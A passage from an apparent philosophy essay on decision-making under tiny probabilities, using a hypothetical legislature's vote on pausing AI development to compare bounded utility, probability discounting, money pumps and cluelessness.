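| Other civilisations will take our galaxies | No, but a six-month delay costs only a few billionths of them at most on the usual estimates | Partly. Astronomers have measured how space expands, but the estimate of when rivals arrive relies heavily on one date |
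| Distant agents' choices run parallel to ours | Not for a member who gives evidential decision theory 1% or more | Yes. Nobody has measured the correlations or knows which outcome those agents prefer |

The fear of an alien attack during the pause most resembles Pascal's mugging. Even on a generous assumption, the chance that the pause mattered was one in two million, and there is no evidence that aliens are coming. A rule against acting on chances of one in a million or less would rule out acting on this fear, but it would not affect the 2% claim about simulators.

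## Decide whether to cap the value of outcomes

The members could accept the adviser's tiny probabilities but limit how much any outcome can count. They would need a utility function, which gives each outcome a number, and would rank options by the probability-weighted average of these numbers. A bounded utility function sets a maximum and a minimum for the numbers.

A simple one for good outcomes is

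u(v) = B(1 − e^(−v/B)),

where v is the value of the outcome, B is the ceiling and e is about 2.718. When v is small compared with B, u(v) is almost the same as v. As v grows, u(v) approaches B but never passes it. A chance p of any prize, however large, therefore adds at most p × B. The table uses a ceiling of 10,000 units and a chance of one in a million.

| Prize | Utility of the prize | What the chance adds | What it would add with no ceiling |
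|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 952 | 0.00095 | 0.001 |
| 10,000 | 6,321 | 0.0063 | 0.01 |
| 100,000 | 9,999.5 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| 1 billion | 10,000 | 0.01 | 1,000 |

But the adviser threatens a loss, and this formula magnifies losses. A loss of 100,000 units would have a utility of about −220 million. The members therefore also need a floor, and the obvious choice is the mirror image of the cap, which gives a loss of size L the utility −F(1 − e^(−L/F)).

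In the opening example, the pause gave up 10 units but had a 1% chance of averting a loss of 5,000 and a one-in-a-million chance of losing a billion. With a floor on how negative an outcome's value can be, the value of the pause depends on where that floor is.

| Floor (F) | What the adviser's threat costs | Value of the pause |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 29 |
| 1 million | 1 | 39 |
| 100 million | 100 | −60 |
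| 1 billion | 632 | −592 |
| None | 1,000 | −960 |

The vote flips when the floor is about 40 million. The members know nothing about AI or simulators that would help them decide whether the right figure is a million or a hundred million. *Tiny probabilities of great value* warns that a very high cap can still lead to choices that look fanatical. A member who picks a low cap because it gives the answer she wanted hasn't learned anything from the calculation.

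A floor also doesn't weaken the milder version of the threat, which had a probability of 1%. Without a floor, a loss of 4,000 units was enough to cancel the benefit of the pause. With a floor of 10,000, a loss of about 3,480 is enough, because the floor also reduces the loss counted for the disaster that the pause might avert.

### Diminishing returns are not a ceiling

Diminishing returns to extra value may not settle the problem, though people often assume they do. The curve from Bostrom's timing model, x^0.74, flattens but never stops rising. On that curve, a prize with a one-in-a-million chance has to be about 130 million times as large as a certain prize to be worth as much, rather than a million times. A Pascal's mugger can make up the difference by adding two or three zeros to the promised prize.

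That curve has constant relative risk aversion, so the utility of x years is x^(1−γ)/(1−γ), here with γ = 0.26. If γ is above 1, utility has a ceiling. With γ = 2, for example, utility is −1/x, which can never rise above zero, and going from 40 years to 1,400 covers 97% of the distance to that ceiling. But this curve falls without limit as x approaches zero, so someone who followed it would be fanatical about losses and refuse any chance of dying at once, however slim, for any number of extra years.

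Caution about risk doesn't cap the value of outcomes either. In the philosopher Lara Buchak's theory, as Beckstead and Thomas explain, a person multiplies the utility of a long-shot prize by a function of its probability. If that function is the square, a one-in-a-million chance counts as one in a trillion, and a prize with a trillion times the utility of a certain one is still valued equally.

Russell separates two ways to understand a ceiling on value. On the first, each additional happy life adds less goodness to the world, until the trillionth adds almost nothing. On the second, each life adds as much as the last, but a rational person gives additional value less weight when she chooses between gambles. Both readings can produce the same rankings, so the members could use the formula without choosing between them. The second is easier to defend to the trillionth person because it doesn't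 imply that their life adds almost nothing.

### The case for a ceiling

In *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, Kosonen (2022) imagines Pascal, an expected utility maximiser who sets no upper limit on the value of outcomes. Satan offers to flip a coin. On heads he will create a vast number of happy planets, and on tails everyone on Earth will suffer excruciating pain for fifty years, after which he will return with the same offer. Over 20 million offers, the chance of ever getting heads is one in a googolplex, but the prize is a thousand googolplex planets, so Pascal accepts every time. The story undermines the common defence that maximising expected utility is almost certain to work out best in the long run, since here it is almost certain to produce a billion years of torture.

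A more technical argument for a cap uses continuity, one of the standard axioms of expected utility theory. Continuity implies that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then a gamble between A and C is worse than B when the chance of A is small enough. Let A be a St Petersburg game with infinite expected utility, B a pleasant afternoon and C nothing. Any gamble with a chance of A, however small, has infinite expected utility, so none is worse than B. To keep the axiom, we have to rule out infinite expected utilities, and a cap on utility does that.

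I find this argument less decisive than it sounds, because it depends on gambles with infinitely many possible outcomes or on a single infinitely good outcome. Someone who applies the axioms only to gambles with finitely many outcomes, each of finite value, can satisfy them all without capping value.

The ceiling gives the St Petersburg game a finite value. If B is 1,000 lives, the game is worth about as much as saving 10 lives for certain, and if B is a million, about 20. The game is no longer better than every prize it could give, so nobody can exploit its owner with the trick that cost her $50. Infinite prizes also no longer outweigh everything else. An endless happy life has a utility of B, so the members can again treat jobs and health as more than tiebreakers.

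The curve x^0.74, which has no ceiling, can explain the preference Bostrom noted for one certain galaxy over a 1% chance of a hundred, so that preference doesn't show that people have a ceiling. A hundred galaxies are worth about 30 times as much as one on that curve, so a 1% chance of them is worth about 0.3 of a galaxy. The gamble becomes the better choice once the prize passes about 500 galaxies. To show that people have a ceiling, we would have to find that they prefer one certain galaxy to a small chance of *any* number of galaxies. That would be hard to establish, because few of us have a clear idea of what we would do with more than one.

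### What happens near the ceiling

Suppose the ceiling is a million lives. Saving ten million people for certain then has 99.995% of the maximum utility, so it is better than a 99.995% chance of saving any larger number, including everyone who will ever live. Beckstead and Thomas call this timidity, and it gets worse when the larger payoff was already unlikely.

They imagine a raffle with a 10% chance of triggering a machine that saves 1,000 people. An engineer offers to improve the machine so that it saves 10,000, except in the 1% of runs when it fails and saves only 999. That is plainly a good change. The next version saves 100,000, or 998 when it fails, and so on. After a thousand changes, the machine saves 10¹⁰⁰³ people, or nobody when it fails.

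With a ceiling of 200 lives, we should accept the first change and reject the second. The second change saves 90,000 more people with a probability of 9.9%, and one fewer with a probability of 0.1%. But the value of saving 10,000 people is already so close to the ceiling that saving another 90,000 adds less value than saving that one person. With a higher ceiling, the same problem arises at larger numbers.

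The floor causes a similar problem. Take a floor of 10,000 units and compare a certain loss of 20,000 with an even chance of losing either 10,000 or a million. The certain loss has a utility of −8,647 and the gamble −8,161, so the rule ranks the gamble higher, although its expected loss is 505,000. In a bad enough situation, the rule favours extreme risks because utility can't fall much further. Beckstead and Thomas are especially sceptical of floors, since another year of misery doesn't seem less bad because many others came before it. In Kosonen's coin-toss example, the chance of one more lollipop on tails makes up for a vast number of extra unhappy lives on heads.

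### If the universe is already full of value

If the members add up value across the whole cosmos, how close we are to the ceiling now depends on who else exists. This is a form of the Egyptology objection, with aliens and simulators in place of ancient Egyptians.

Let W be the value of everything we can't affect. With the formula above,

u(W + v) = B − e^(−W/B) × (B − u(v)).

A background of W good lives multiplies the value of every difference we could make by e^(−W/B), where B is the ceiling. If the ceiling is a trillion good lives, saving all eight billion people on Earth counts for almost eight billion lives in an otherwise empty universe. If other civilisations already contain 30 trillion good lives, the factor is about one in ten trillion, and saving everyone on Earth counts for less than a thousandth of one life.

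As long as the members know W, every effect on lives shrinks by the same factor, so they would still rank two policies as they would in an empty universe. Other bounded functions can change the ranking. The cap causes problems when members also care about something outside the total. For example, a member who would break a promise in order to save a thousand lives in an empty universe would not break it to save all of humanity in a full one.

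The results get stranger when members don't know W. Suppose a member thinks there is a 99% chance that the universe holds those 30 trillion lives and a 1% chance that it is empty. She can choose a policy that saves all eight billion people only if the universe is full, or one that saves a thousand people only if it is empty. The first has an expected utility of about 0.0007 and the second about 10, so she should choose the second, even though the cap was meant to stop her from betting on long shots. Beckstead and Thomas give a similar case, in which the citizens of a utopia should devote themselves to helping a few people who would benefit only if an unlikely conspiracy theory about a terrible past were true.

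A cap can greatly weaken the adviser's arguments, however good they are. Simulators, alien civilisations and distant legislatures would all add lives to the cosmos. If those lives bring the total value near the cap, any disaster that strikes us in a universe containing them counts for almost nothing. The members could then dismiss the 2% claim about simulators without asking what simulators want. That seems far too easy, because the disaster would still kill just as many people on Earth.

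They also couldn't be sure that the total is near the ceiling. It could be near the floor if the cosmos contains mostly misery, or near zero if good and bad roughly cancel, in which case nothing shrinks. To apply the cap, the members would need to know the sum of all the good and bad in existence, which is harder to estimate than anything the adviser has asked them to accept. Bostrom points out that if space has a certain geometry and is much the same everywhere, it is infinite and contains infinitely many civilisations. If the good in it outweighs the bad without limit, every option has a utility of exactly B, so no vote is better than any other.

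It is reasonable for our choices to depend somewhat on the rest of the universe. Many people would care more about human survival if we were the only thinking creatures anywhere, and Russell used linked coin games to show that we can't make our choices completely independent of distant events without giving up something else. But a factor of ten trillion is hard to accept on those grounds.

### Capping only the difference we make

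One repair is to apply the ceiling and floor to the difference each option makes, rather than to the value of the whole universe. The members would compare each option with some default and work out the difference in every possible case. Aliens who exist whatever the legislature does would then not affect the calculation.

Beckstead and Thomas mention this idea and note that the known objections to it apply to timid views in general. To see what can go wrong, suppose AI could develop in three equally likely ways, and the legislature has three bills that would save the following numbers of lives, in millions.

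| | First way | Second way | Third way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bill A | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Bill B | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Bill C | 3 | 1 | 2 |

Each bill offers the same chances of the same results, so they should be equally good. But suppose no gain or loss can count for more than a million lives. Replacing A with B saves a million more people in two cases and two million fewer in the third. Each gain counts as 632,000 lives and the loss as 865,000, so the two gains together outweigh the loss, and B is better than A. By the same calculation, C is better than B, and A is better than C.

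A member who follows this rule would accept each swap even if it meant saving 300,000 fewer people in every case. After three swaps she would be back with the pattern of Bill A, with 900,000 fewer people saved however AI develops. She could avoid this cycle by comparing every bill with one fixed default, such as A. But she would still accept a version of B that saves 300,000 fewer people in every case, even though its chances are plainly worse than A's.

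The repair also applies a separate cap to each decision, so if someone splits one enormous threat into many, each gets its own cap. Even a cap on the total has a milder version of this problem. Kosonen notes that it may not protect people from a mugger who keeps coming back with the same offer.

### One person's preferences and everyone's lives

A cap on value is easiest to accept for one person's preferences about her own life. After ten thousand happy years, another thousand might well matter less to her than the first thousand. A cap is much harder to accept in public policy, where the additional years belong to other people, whose lives aren't worth less to them because billions of others already have good ones.

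Kosonen turns this into a proof that a capped total conflicts with *ex ante* Pareto. Under this principle, one option is better overall than another if it gives everyone prospects at least as good and gives someone better prospects.

Suppose Alice has a well-being of 1 and can take a gamble that raises it by 3 if the harvest is good and lowers it by 1 if the harvest is bad, with even odds. She judges the gamble worth taking. Her neighbours have a combined well-being of 300 after a good harvest and zero after a bad one. If the value of total well-being is capped at 100, her possible gain counts as only about 0.15, because it would come when that value is already near the cap, while her possible loss counts as about 1. An official who maximises the capped value would forbid the gamble, although it is better for Alice and affects nobody else.

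Giving Alice a different attitude to risk won't avoid the conflict. Suppose a gamble would raise or lower her well-being by the same amount, with even odds. If the official never ranks it below doing nothing, however well off everyone else is, then each additional step of well-being must count for at least as much as the one before, so value has no ceiling. By similar reasoning, value has no floor if he never ranks the gamble above doing nothing. If value has both a ceiling and a floor, he must oppose the gamble at some totals of well-being and favour it at others. Alice's own view of the gamble needn't depend on how well off other people are, so at some total he will overrule her.

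This result is closely related to a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, which says that if individuals and society both follow expected utility theory, and society respects unanimous preferences, then social utility must be a weighted sum of individual utilities. Cibinel reports that, under weak assumptions, a sum of this kind also follows from *ex ante* Pareto and the principle that an option is better if it turns out better in every case. If there is no limit on how many people there might be, a sum with equal weights has no upper bound. Ranking worlds by average well-being would keep values bounded, but then adding a few people in misery could be better than adding many people whose lives are good but below average.

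Members who want to include future generations must therefore either cap the total, which sometimes overrules what everyone wants, or leave it uncapped, which lets a large enough threat decide the vote. Kosonen thinks overruling unanimous preferences counts against capped totals, but she doesn't use this to argue for ignoring small probabilities instead, because that sometimes does the same.

Members who count only people now alive can avoid the choice by applying a ceiling and a floor to the value of each person's own life and adding up the results. With eight billion people, the sum can't exceed eight billion times the personal ceiling. Ranking outcomes by this sum also never goes against a unanimous preference, because the sum depends only on what each person wants for herself. Members still have to say how bad the worst outcome for one person could be, but they have some experience thinking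 about that.

Suppose they decide that the punishment is ten times as bad as losing the 1,120 years a person could expect at an initial risk of 20%. A one-in-a-million chance of it then counts like losing about four days of life, which is little compared with the nine months that the pause adds. But the claim about simulators gives the same punishment a 2% chance, which counts like losing more than two centuries. No floor that takes the punishment seriously would change that result.

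## Decide whether to ignore very small probabilities

The members could ignore any threat whose probability is low enough, instead of capping how much it can count. Philosophers call this probability discounting. Nicolaus Bernoulli, who introduced the St Petersburg game in 1713, soon afterwards suggested ignoring very improbable cases, however much they add to the expected value.

In 1777 the French naturalist Buffon proposed a threshold based on mortality tables, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox*. The tables gave a 56-year-old man a chance of about 1 in 10,000 of dying within a day, which a man of that age who feels healthy ignores. Kosonen lists two other thresholds, from Buffon's contemporary Condorcet and the philosopher Bradley Monton. The last column below shows what the St Petersburg game (2 lives for one flip, doubling with each further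 flip) is worth to someone who ignores every result less likely than the threshold.

| Proposer | Threshold | Reason | Value of the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buffon | 1 in 10,000 | A healthy man of 56 doesn't worry about dying today | 13 lives |
| Condorcet | 1 in 144,768 | A man of 47 is this much likelier to die today than a man of 37, and loses no sleep over it | 17 lives |
| Monton | About 1 in 2 quadrillion | Nobody needs to plan for a fair coin landing tails 50 times in a row | 50 lives |

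Buffon's reason is weak because people may ignore risks they shouldn't. A daily risk of death of 1 in 10,000 adds up to about 3.5% a year, but someone who dismissed it each day would never prepare for it by, for example, making a will.

The mathematician d'Alembert agreed with Buffon. According to *st petersburg paradox* (2017), a history blog post, he thought that "no reasonable man" would prefer a 1% chance of 99,000 coins to a 99% chance of 1,000, although both are worth 990 coins on average. Most of us would probably agree, but 1% is a hundred times Buffon's threshold, so the example supports ordinary caution about risk more than it supports ignoring very small probabilities.

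### Permission or requirement

The philosopher Nicholas Smith revived the idea in *Is Evaluative Compositionality a Requirement of Rationality?* (2014). Decision theory already includes a rule to ignore outcomes with a probability of exactly zero. Smith argues that no one can be required to follow a rule with infinite precision, so anyone who ignores outcomes whose probability is within some small distance of zero has followed it well enough. The threshold can vary from one decision to another.

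This permits people to ignore small probabilities but doesn't require them to. Monton goes further in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, arguing that we *should* treat very small probabilities as zero, whatever is at stake. He lets each person choose a threshold, within reason.

The difference matters for Friday's vote. If Smith is right, a member can rationally ignore the adviser's one-in-a-million threat, but a colleague can also rationally vote against the pause because of it. To persuade the colleague, the member would need to argue that rationality requires ignoring very small probabilities, and also argue for a particular threshold. A personal threshold may suit someone deciding how to spend her own money, but it is of little use to a legislature that has to reach one decision.

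Any fixed threshold also leaves some long shots to consider. Beckstead and Thomas point out that a chance just above the threshold can still outweigh any sure good if the prize is large enough. Under Monton's threshold, that chance is about one in 2 quadrillion, and hardly anyone would find relying on it less objectionable than relying on a slightly smaller one. Raising the threshold to Buffon's level removes more of these cases, but it also means ignoring risks that sensible people take seriously.

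### What exactly to ignore

The simplest way to ignore very small probabilities is to drop improbable outcomes and scale up the remaining probabilities so that they add to 1. Another version drops improbable states of the world, such as a particular number coming up in a draw. A third drops the best and worst results of each option (the tails), up to a fixed total probability at each end. All three can use the ignored possibilities to break ties.

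Kosonen describes a gamble on which they disagree. Someone draws a number from 1 to 100. Option A pays $10 on the numbers 1 to 50, $100 on 51 and nothing on the rest. Option B is the same, except that 50 pays $100 instead of $10. B is plainly better, since it never pays less and might pay more. The table uses an unrealistically high threshold of 3% to keep the arithmetic short.

| What one ignores | Value of A | Value of B | Choice |
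|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $6.00 | $6.90 | B |
| Improbable outcomes | $5.05 | $5.00 | A |
| Improbable states, one draw for both options | $5.00 | $5.00 | B, on the tiebreak |
| Improbable states, a separate draw for each option | $5.05 | $5.00 | A |
| The tails | $5.11 | $5.11 | B, on the tiebreak |

Dropping the $100 outcome removes a 1% chance from A and a 2% chance from B, so B's extra chance of a large prize is ignored while A keeps its extra chance of $10. Dropping states instead of outcomes avoids this mistake when one draw settles both options, but not when there are two draws.

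Dropping states can also make preferences circular. Suppose a member ignores any state with a probability below 2%. Option X pays $1,000 on numbers 1 and 2, which have a probability of 1% each, and nothing otherwise. Y always pays $10, and Z pays $1,000 on number 1 and $1 otherwise. She prefers X to Y, because numbers 1 and 2 form a single 2% state in that comparison and X is worth $20. She prefers Y to Z, because she ignores number 1. But she prefers Z to X, because both pay $1,000 on number 1 and only X does on number 2, so the two numbers are separate 1% states. She ignores both, and on the remaining numbers Z pays $1 and X pays nothing.

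Cutting the tails is the most defensible of the three, since it depends only on how likely each level of value is. The other two face the objection that they depend on how finely we divide the possibilities. For example, a shuffled pack of cards can end up in about 8 × 10⁶⁷ different orders, each far less likely than any threshold in the table, yet one of them is certain to occur. The usual fix is to count results of equal value as one, but this fails if every result has a slightly different value. Cutting the tails still works in that case, because it keeps the middle of the range.

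A member could unfairly dismiss the adviser's 1% claim about simulators by splitting it into 10,000 equally likely stories, each with its own motive and method of punishment. Each story would have a one-in-a-million chance of being true, so she could ignore them all without having learned anything about simulators.

Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, adds that people who ignore an improbable state become indifferent to whether its risk is small or much smaller, and to whether its outcome is bad or far worse. They could use the ignored state to break ties, but that helps only when the options are otherwise exactly equal, which is rare in decisions about a national law.

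### Ignored risks add up

*Most small probabilities aren't Pascalian* gives a rough estimate of 8 in a million for the risk of injury from crossing a road once without looking, which is below Buffon's threshold. Someone who did it once a day for sixty years would have about a 16% chance of being injured at least once.

The same thing happens when a risk is spread over many people. In Kosonen's example, someone fires a gun into the air at a crowded celebration. Everyone enjoys a few seconds of excitement, and each person's chance of being hit is small enough to ignore. If we ignore it for each of them, we must conclude that the shot makes everyone better off, even though the bullet will probably injure somebody.

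Smith and Monton reply that we should evaluate relevantly similar choices together. A person should ask whether to look before crossing roads in general, and whoever holds the gun should consider the whole crowd. This is sensible, but it makes the answer depend on what counts as one choice. Kosonen imagines an asteroid heading for Earth and many defence stations, each with a tiny chance of stopping it. If the operators consider all the stations together, they should all fire. But the operator of a lone station with the same tiny chance of success should ignore that chance and do nothing. It seems odd that an operator's reason to fire should depend on how many other stations exist.

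### Paying to keep a bad gamble

*Money-Pump Arguments* describes a money pump as a case in which someone ends up paying for something she could have kept for free, even though she knew in advance what choices she would face. Kosonen shows that one of the philosopher Johan Gustafsson's money pumps works even against people who ignore the very best and worst outcomes when those are very unlikely.

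Suppose a member ignores the best 1% and the worst 1% of outcomes, measured by probability. She holds a ticket with a 98% chance of paying $1. In the remaining 2% of cases, a fair coin decides whether she wins $1 or loses $1 million, but she may cancel the toss and take nothing. If she faced the toss, she would obviously cancel it.

Before she knows whether there will be a toss, she compares two versions of the ticket. If she can't cancel, she ignores the 1% chance of losing the million, so the ticket seems to be worth a full dollar. If she can cancel, she ignores only half of the 2% chance of getting nothing, so the ticket is worth about 99 cents. She will therefore pay half a cent to give up her right to cancel, even though she could keep the toss for free by not cancelling. She would pay the same if the possible loss were a billion dollars.

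Defenders can reply that she should resolve at the start to go through with the toss and stick to that plan, so that she doesn't need to pay anyone to hold her to it. But then she has to risk a million dollars on a coin toss for the sake of one dollar when she could walk away. Kosonen doesn't think any reasonable view recommends that.

A better defence is that the alternatives have similar problems. Kosonen notes that people who set no limit on utility are also open to money pumps, like the owner of the St Petersburg ticket who paid $50 to keep what she already had. So the half cent alone is not a decisive objection. The greater worry is that the member prefers a 1% chance of ruin to a 2% chance of missing out on a dollar, even if nobody exploits her.

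Some philosophers would ignore only possibilities that we *know* will not happen, which avoids choosing a numerical threshold. Kosonen shows that this can lead to a similar pump, because we can lose knowledge. A woman may know that her lottery ticket won't match all seven numbers, but no longer know it once five have matched. The approach also wouldn't help much against the adviser, because a member who gives the simulation hypothesis a 20% probability can hardly claim to know that no simulators are watching.

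### Choosing without a threshold

*Tiny probabilities of great value* describes an alternative that Tarsney proposed in 2020, which uses stochastic dominance as the only test of rational choice. Any option is permissible unless another one dominates it.

A test that rules out only dominated options seems far too permissive when we consider just the outcomes of the choice itself. Neither saving one life for certain nor a 99% chance of saving a million dominates the other, because the first is certain to save at least one life and the second is more likely to save many. But the test applies to the total value of the world, and we are very uncertain about the rest of it. With enough of this background uncertainty, the option with the higher expected value usually dominates, so the test requires choosing it. Long shots with enormous prizes need more background uncertainty to dominate.

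The calculation is short for one convenient kind of uncertainty. Suppose our best guess about the value of the rest of the world is off by b units on average, and the chance of an error shrinks exponentially with its size. Let s be a sure gain and p the chance of a larger prize x, both unrelated to the background. The long shot dominates when

p ≥ (1 − e^(−s/b))/(1 − e^(−x/b)).

If b is much larger than x, the right-hand side is roughly s/x, so the long shot is required whenever its expected value is clearly higher. If b is much larger than s but x has no limit, the right-hand side can't fall below about s/b, so a long shot with a smaller chance of success is never required, however large the prize.

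Suppose b is a million lives and the sure gain is one life. Taking a one-in-a-thousand chance of saving 1,010 people is then required, although it will almost certainly save nobody. Taking a one-in-ten-million chance remains optional, even if success would save every life the universe could ever hold.

The same formula applies to threats. In the opening example, the pause was worth 40 units and the adviser warned of a one-in-a-million chance of losing a billion. If we treat the 40 as a sure gain, the members must reject the pause when b is at least about 40 million, and may vote either way when it is smaller. If a unit is about one life, someone unsure whether the universe holds trillions of other people may easily be that uncertain. Uncertainty about whether the universe is already full of good lives can therefore make the adviser's threats binding here, whereas with a cap on total value,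 a universe that was already full made them count for almost nothing.

The result also depends on the shape of the uncertainty. If the background follows a bell curve, extreme values are so rare that taking such a long shot is never required, however wide the curve is. The members have no evidence about how likely the universe is to have the most extreme values. The approach replaces an arbitrary threshold with a better-motivated one, but the members would still have to guess where that threshold lies.

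### Which probability to test

A member who accepts a threshold still has to decide which probability to compare with it. In the simulator example, she could choose any row in the table below. The first three rows use the figures from the opening example. The last two assume one chance in a thousand that a delay as short as six months would provoke simulators who dislike delay, and one in a hundred that her own vote decides the bill.

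| What she tests | Probability | Ignored under |
|---|---|---|
| We live in a simulation | 20% | No threshold |
| The simulators would also act on the pace of AI | 2% | No threshold |
| They would also punish delay | 1% | No threshold |
| Six months would also be enough to provoke them | 1 in 100,000 | Buffon's |
| Her own vote would also decide the bill | 1 in 10 million | Buffon's and Condorcet's |

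The adviser would like to stop at the first row, and an opponent could keep adding conditions until the claim's probability falls below any threshold. The fourth row is the right one for the legislature. The earlier rows leave out conditions that the threat requires, since the existence of simulators does no harm by itself. Using the last row would repeat the asteroid operators' mistake, because every member could then ignore a danger that the whole legislature would create.

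The versions of discounting disagree even in the fourth row. Suppose the simulators would kill everyone, and the risk that AI does so is already 20%. Everyone dying is then too likely to be dropped as an improbable outcome or cut off with the worst 1 in 10,000 of what might happen. Someone who drops outcomes (counting results of equal value as one) or cuts tails must count the extra chance of extinction from the simulators, while someone who drops states can ignore it. The extra chance reduces expected life by only about four days, so it wouldn't change the vote at an initial risk of 20%, where the pause adds about nine months. Cutting tails would let someone ignore the threat only if the punishment were much worse than extinction.

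Tarsney notes that, in general, cutting the tails doesn't stop us from giving great weight to slight changes in middling risks. He also describes a version that would. It compares two options percentile by percentile, from worst result to best, and picks the one that is better at almost every percentile, however much worse it is at the rest. A member who used it would accept all thousand policies in his earlier example, and the world would be certain to end up worse than it was.

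A threshold for ignoring small probabilities doesn't affect the argument about the race for galaxies, because the loss there is tiny but its probability is high. It could rule out the argument about an alien attack during the pause. The chance that the attack would matter was one in two million, which Buffon and Condorcet would ignore but Monton would not.

For acausal influence, the answer depends on whether the members apply a threshold to their influence on one distant agent or on all of them. Suppose a vote makes each of a trillion agents more likely to cooperate by one part in 100,000. Each change is below Buffon's threshold, but together they add about ten million expected cooperators. If the members instead apply a threshold to their confidence in evidential decision theory, even 1% confidence is far above every threshold in the table.

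### Why regulators act on small risks

Governments regularly act on probabilities that Buffon would have ignored. If a product gives each of 300 million people a one-in-a-million chance of dying this year, we should expect about 300 deaths, and some are practically certain. If instead there is a one-in-a-million chance that simulators kill all 300 million at once, the expected number of deaths is also 300, but almost certainly nobody will die.

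A regulator can also check the product's figure against injury records and would soon notice if the true risk were one in ten thousand, whereas nobody could detect the same error in an estimate about simulators.

Regulators have a tradition of ignoring "de minimis" risks, those too small to bother with. Tarsney observes that writers on the subject tend to treat this as a rule of thumb for policymakers rather than a basic principle of rationality. As a rule of thumb, a probability threshold could help the legislature's staff decide which of the adviser's claims to consider. They would apply it to the whole effect of the bill, and lower it when a risk is well measured or when they expect many similar decisions.

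## Weigh arguments that point in opposite directions

The usual probability thresholds don't exclude the 2% claim about simulators, so the members still have to compare it with its opposite. Critics of Pascal's wager made the same kind of comparison in the many-gods objection. The wager assumes that the only possible god rewards belief, but there might instead be a god who rewards honest doubters and punishes people who believe for the sake of the prize. If the two gods are equally probable and the stakes are the same, neither belief nor doubt has an advantage.

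Similarly, for each of the adviser's simulators that would punish delay, one can imagine another that would punish haste. Suppose the pause is worth 40 units on ordinary grounds, as in the opening example, and either kind of simulator would destroy L units. If d is the probability that the simulators punish delay and h the probability that they punish haste, the pause is worth 40 − (d − h) × L. The table shows how far d must exceed h before the members should reject the pause.

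| Loss the simulators would cause | Difference that reverses the vote |
|---|---|
| 4,000 units | 1 percentage point |
| 1 million | 4 in 100,000 |
| 1 billion | 4 in 100 million |
| 1 trillion | 4 in 100 billion |

If the loss has no limit, any difference between the two probabilities can reverse the vote if the loss is large enough. Nobody can compare two guesses about simulators to within 4 in 100 billion, so judging them roughly equal doesn't help. The members need either a limit on the loss or a reason to think the two probabilities are exactly equal.

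### When opposite stories cancel

In *Cluelessness*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves describes cases where there is such a reason. Someone stops to help an old woman across the road. This delays other people by a few seconds, which leads some of them to conceive different children, and what those children do affects everyone after them. These effects don't fade, and they probably don't cancel out. If an act has a million later effects, each equally likely to add or subtract one life, the total will differ from zero by about 800 lives on average.

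In *Maximal cluelessness*, Mogensen (2019) repeats a priest's story about a boy who rescued the young Adolf Hitler from drowning in the Danube. Nobody on the riverbank had any reason to expect that the rescue would lead to a dictator rather than prevent one. Every story in which helping leads to a dictator has an exact, equally plausible counterpart in which not helping does. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness. The later effects cancel out in expectation, even though the actual effects almost certainly won't.

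This reasoning relies on the principle of indifference, which gives equal probabilities to possibilities when the evidence favours none of them. Without restrictions, the principle produces contradictory probabilities. If all you know about a book is that its cover has a single colour, red is 50% likely if you divide the possibilities into red and not red, but 10% likely if you divide them into ten colours. Greaves thinks that the principle needs restrictions nobody has yet worked out, but that we can't do without the principle. We rely on it when we give an unfamiliar coin a 50% chance of landing heads, and medical researchers rely on something like it when they interpret trials.

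The members could easily misuse the principle. If they list two motives for punishing delay and one for punishing haste, and treat all three as equally likely, they will rate punishment for delay 33 percentage points more likely than punishment for haste only because of how they wrote the list. A safer test is to swap "delay" and "haste" in the adviser's story and see whether the new story is just as plausible. A story about a simulator who likes speed passes this test because a simulator who likes slowness is just as easy to imagine, so the two cancel.

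### Real reasons on both sides

Some opposing arguments rest on different kinds of reasons, so the principle of indifference doesn't justify giving them equal weight. For example, Bostrom's reason for thinking that the cosmic host dislikes delay was that a delay might become permanent. The best reason for thinking that the host favours delay is that researchers would have longer to make a superintelligence friendly to the host.

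Greaves uses the term "complex cluelessness" for cases where we have reasons to expect one option's remote effects to be better, different reasons to expect the other's to be better, and no clear way to weigh them. Her example is a charity that prevents malaria with bed nets. Saving children changes the size of the population, and there are serious arguments both that the world has too many people and that it has too few. The effects of this change may well be larger than the benefit to the children. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) argues that the distinction between simple and complex cases fails, and that cluelessness is a worse problem than Greaves believes.

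Greaves isn't sure how much complex cluelessness should worry us. Decisions about going to war, changing jobs or having children have the same structure, and most people make them without despair. In *Cluelessness*, a forum post that summarises a longer series, DiGiovanni (2026) answers that we can trust our judgement where we understand how things work and have often succeeded in similar cases. We have neither advantage when judging what would be best for the whole cosmos.

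DiGiovanni argues mainly from unawareness, meaning that we have never thought of many possible consequences of our acts, or have thought of them only vaguely. To prefer an act for its total consequences, we need some reason to expect that we would rate it higher if we knew all of them and could add them up. Our understanding is too coarse to give us such a reason, so we have no impartial reason to prefer any act to any other. Other values, such as honesty and compassion, can still guide us.

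One could reply that the unknown effects are as likely to be good as bad. DiGiovanni objects that discovering a new consequence should change what we expect of those still undiscovered, which breaks the symmetry. This objection isn't decisive, because someone can reasonably start with equal probabilities and revise them later. A better objection is that the possibilities we think of are a biased sample. DiGiovanni (2025), in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, develops a version of expected value that allows for unawareness, and argues that it usually can't rank our options. *Announcing*, the notice for a competition to find flaws in his argument, said that nobody had yet produced a definitive critique.

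### A range instead of a number

A member who can't weigh the reasons might hold a range of probabilities instead of one. Philosophers call these imprecise probabilities and represent them by a set of probability functions, each compatible with the evidence.

*Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which such a set produces no ranking. A donor can pay for bed nets, which are worth 10 units to a child, or grant a sick child's wish, which is worth 1. Future generations lose 100 units if resources run out and gain 50 if they don't.

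| | Total if resources run out | Total if they don't | Chance that they run out | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bed nets | −90 | 60 | 30% to 80% | −60 to 15 |
| Wish | −99 | 51 | 30% | 6 |

The nets are better if the chance of running out is below 36% and worse if it is above, and the donor's evidence allows both. Even if the wish were worth another unit, the donor still couldn't rank the two options. They therefore aren't tied, since a small bonus to one side would break a tie.

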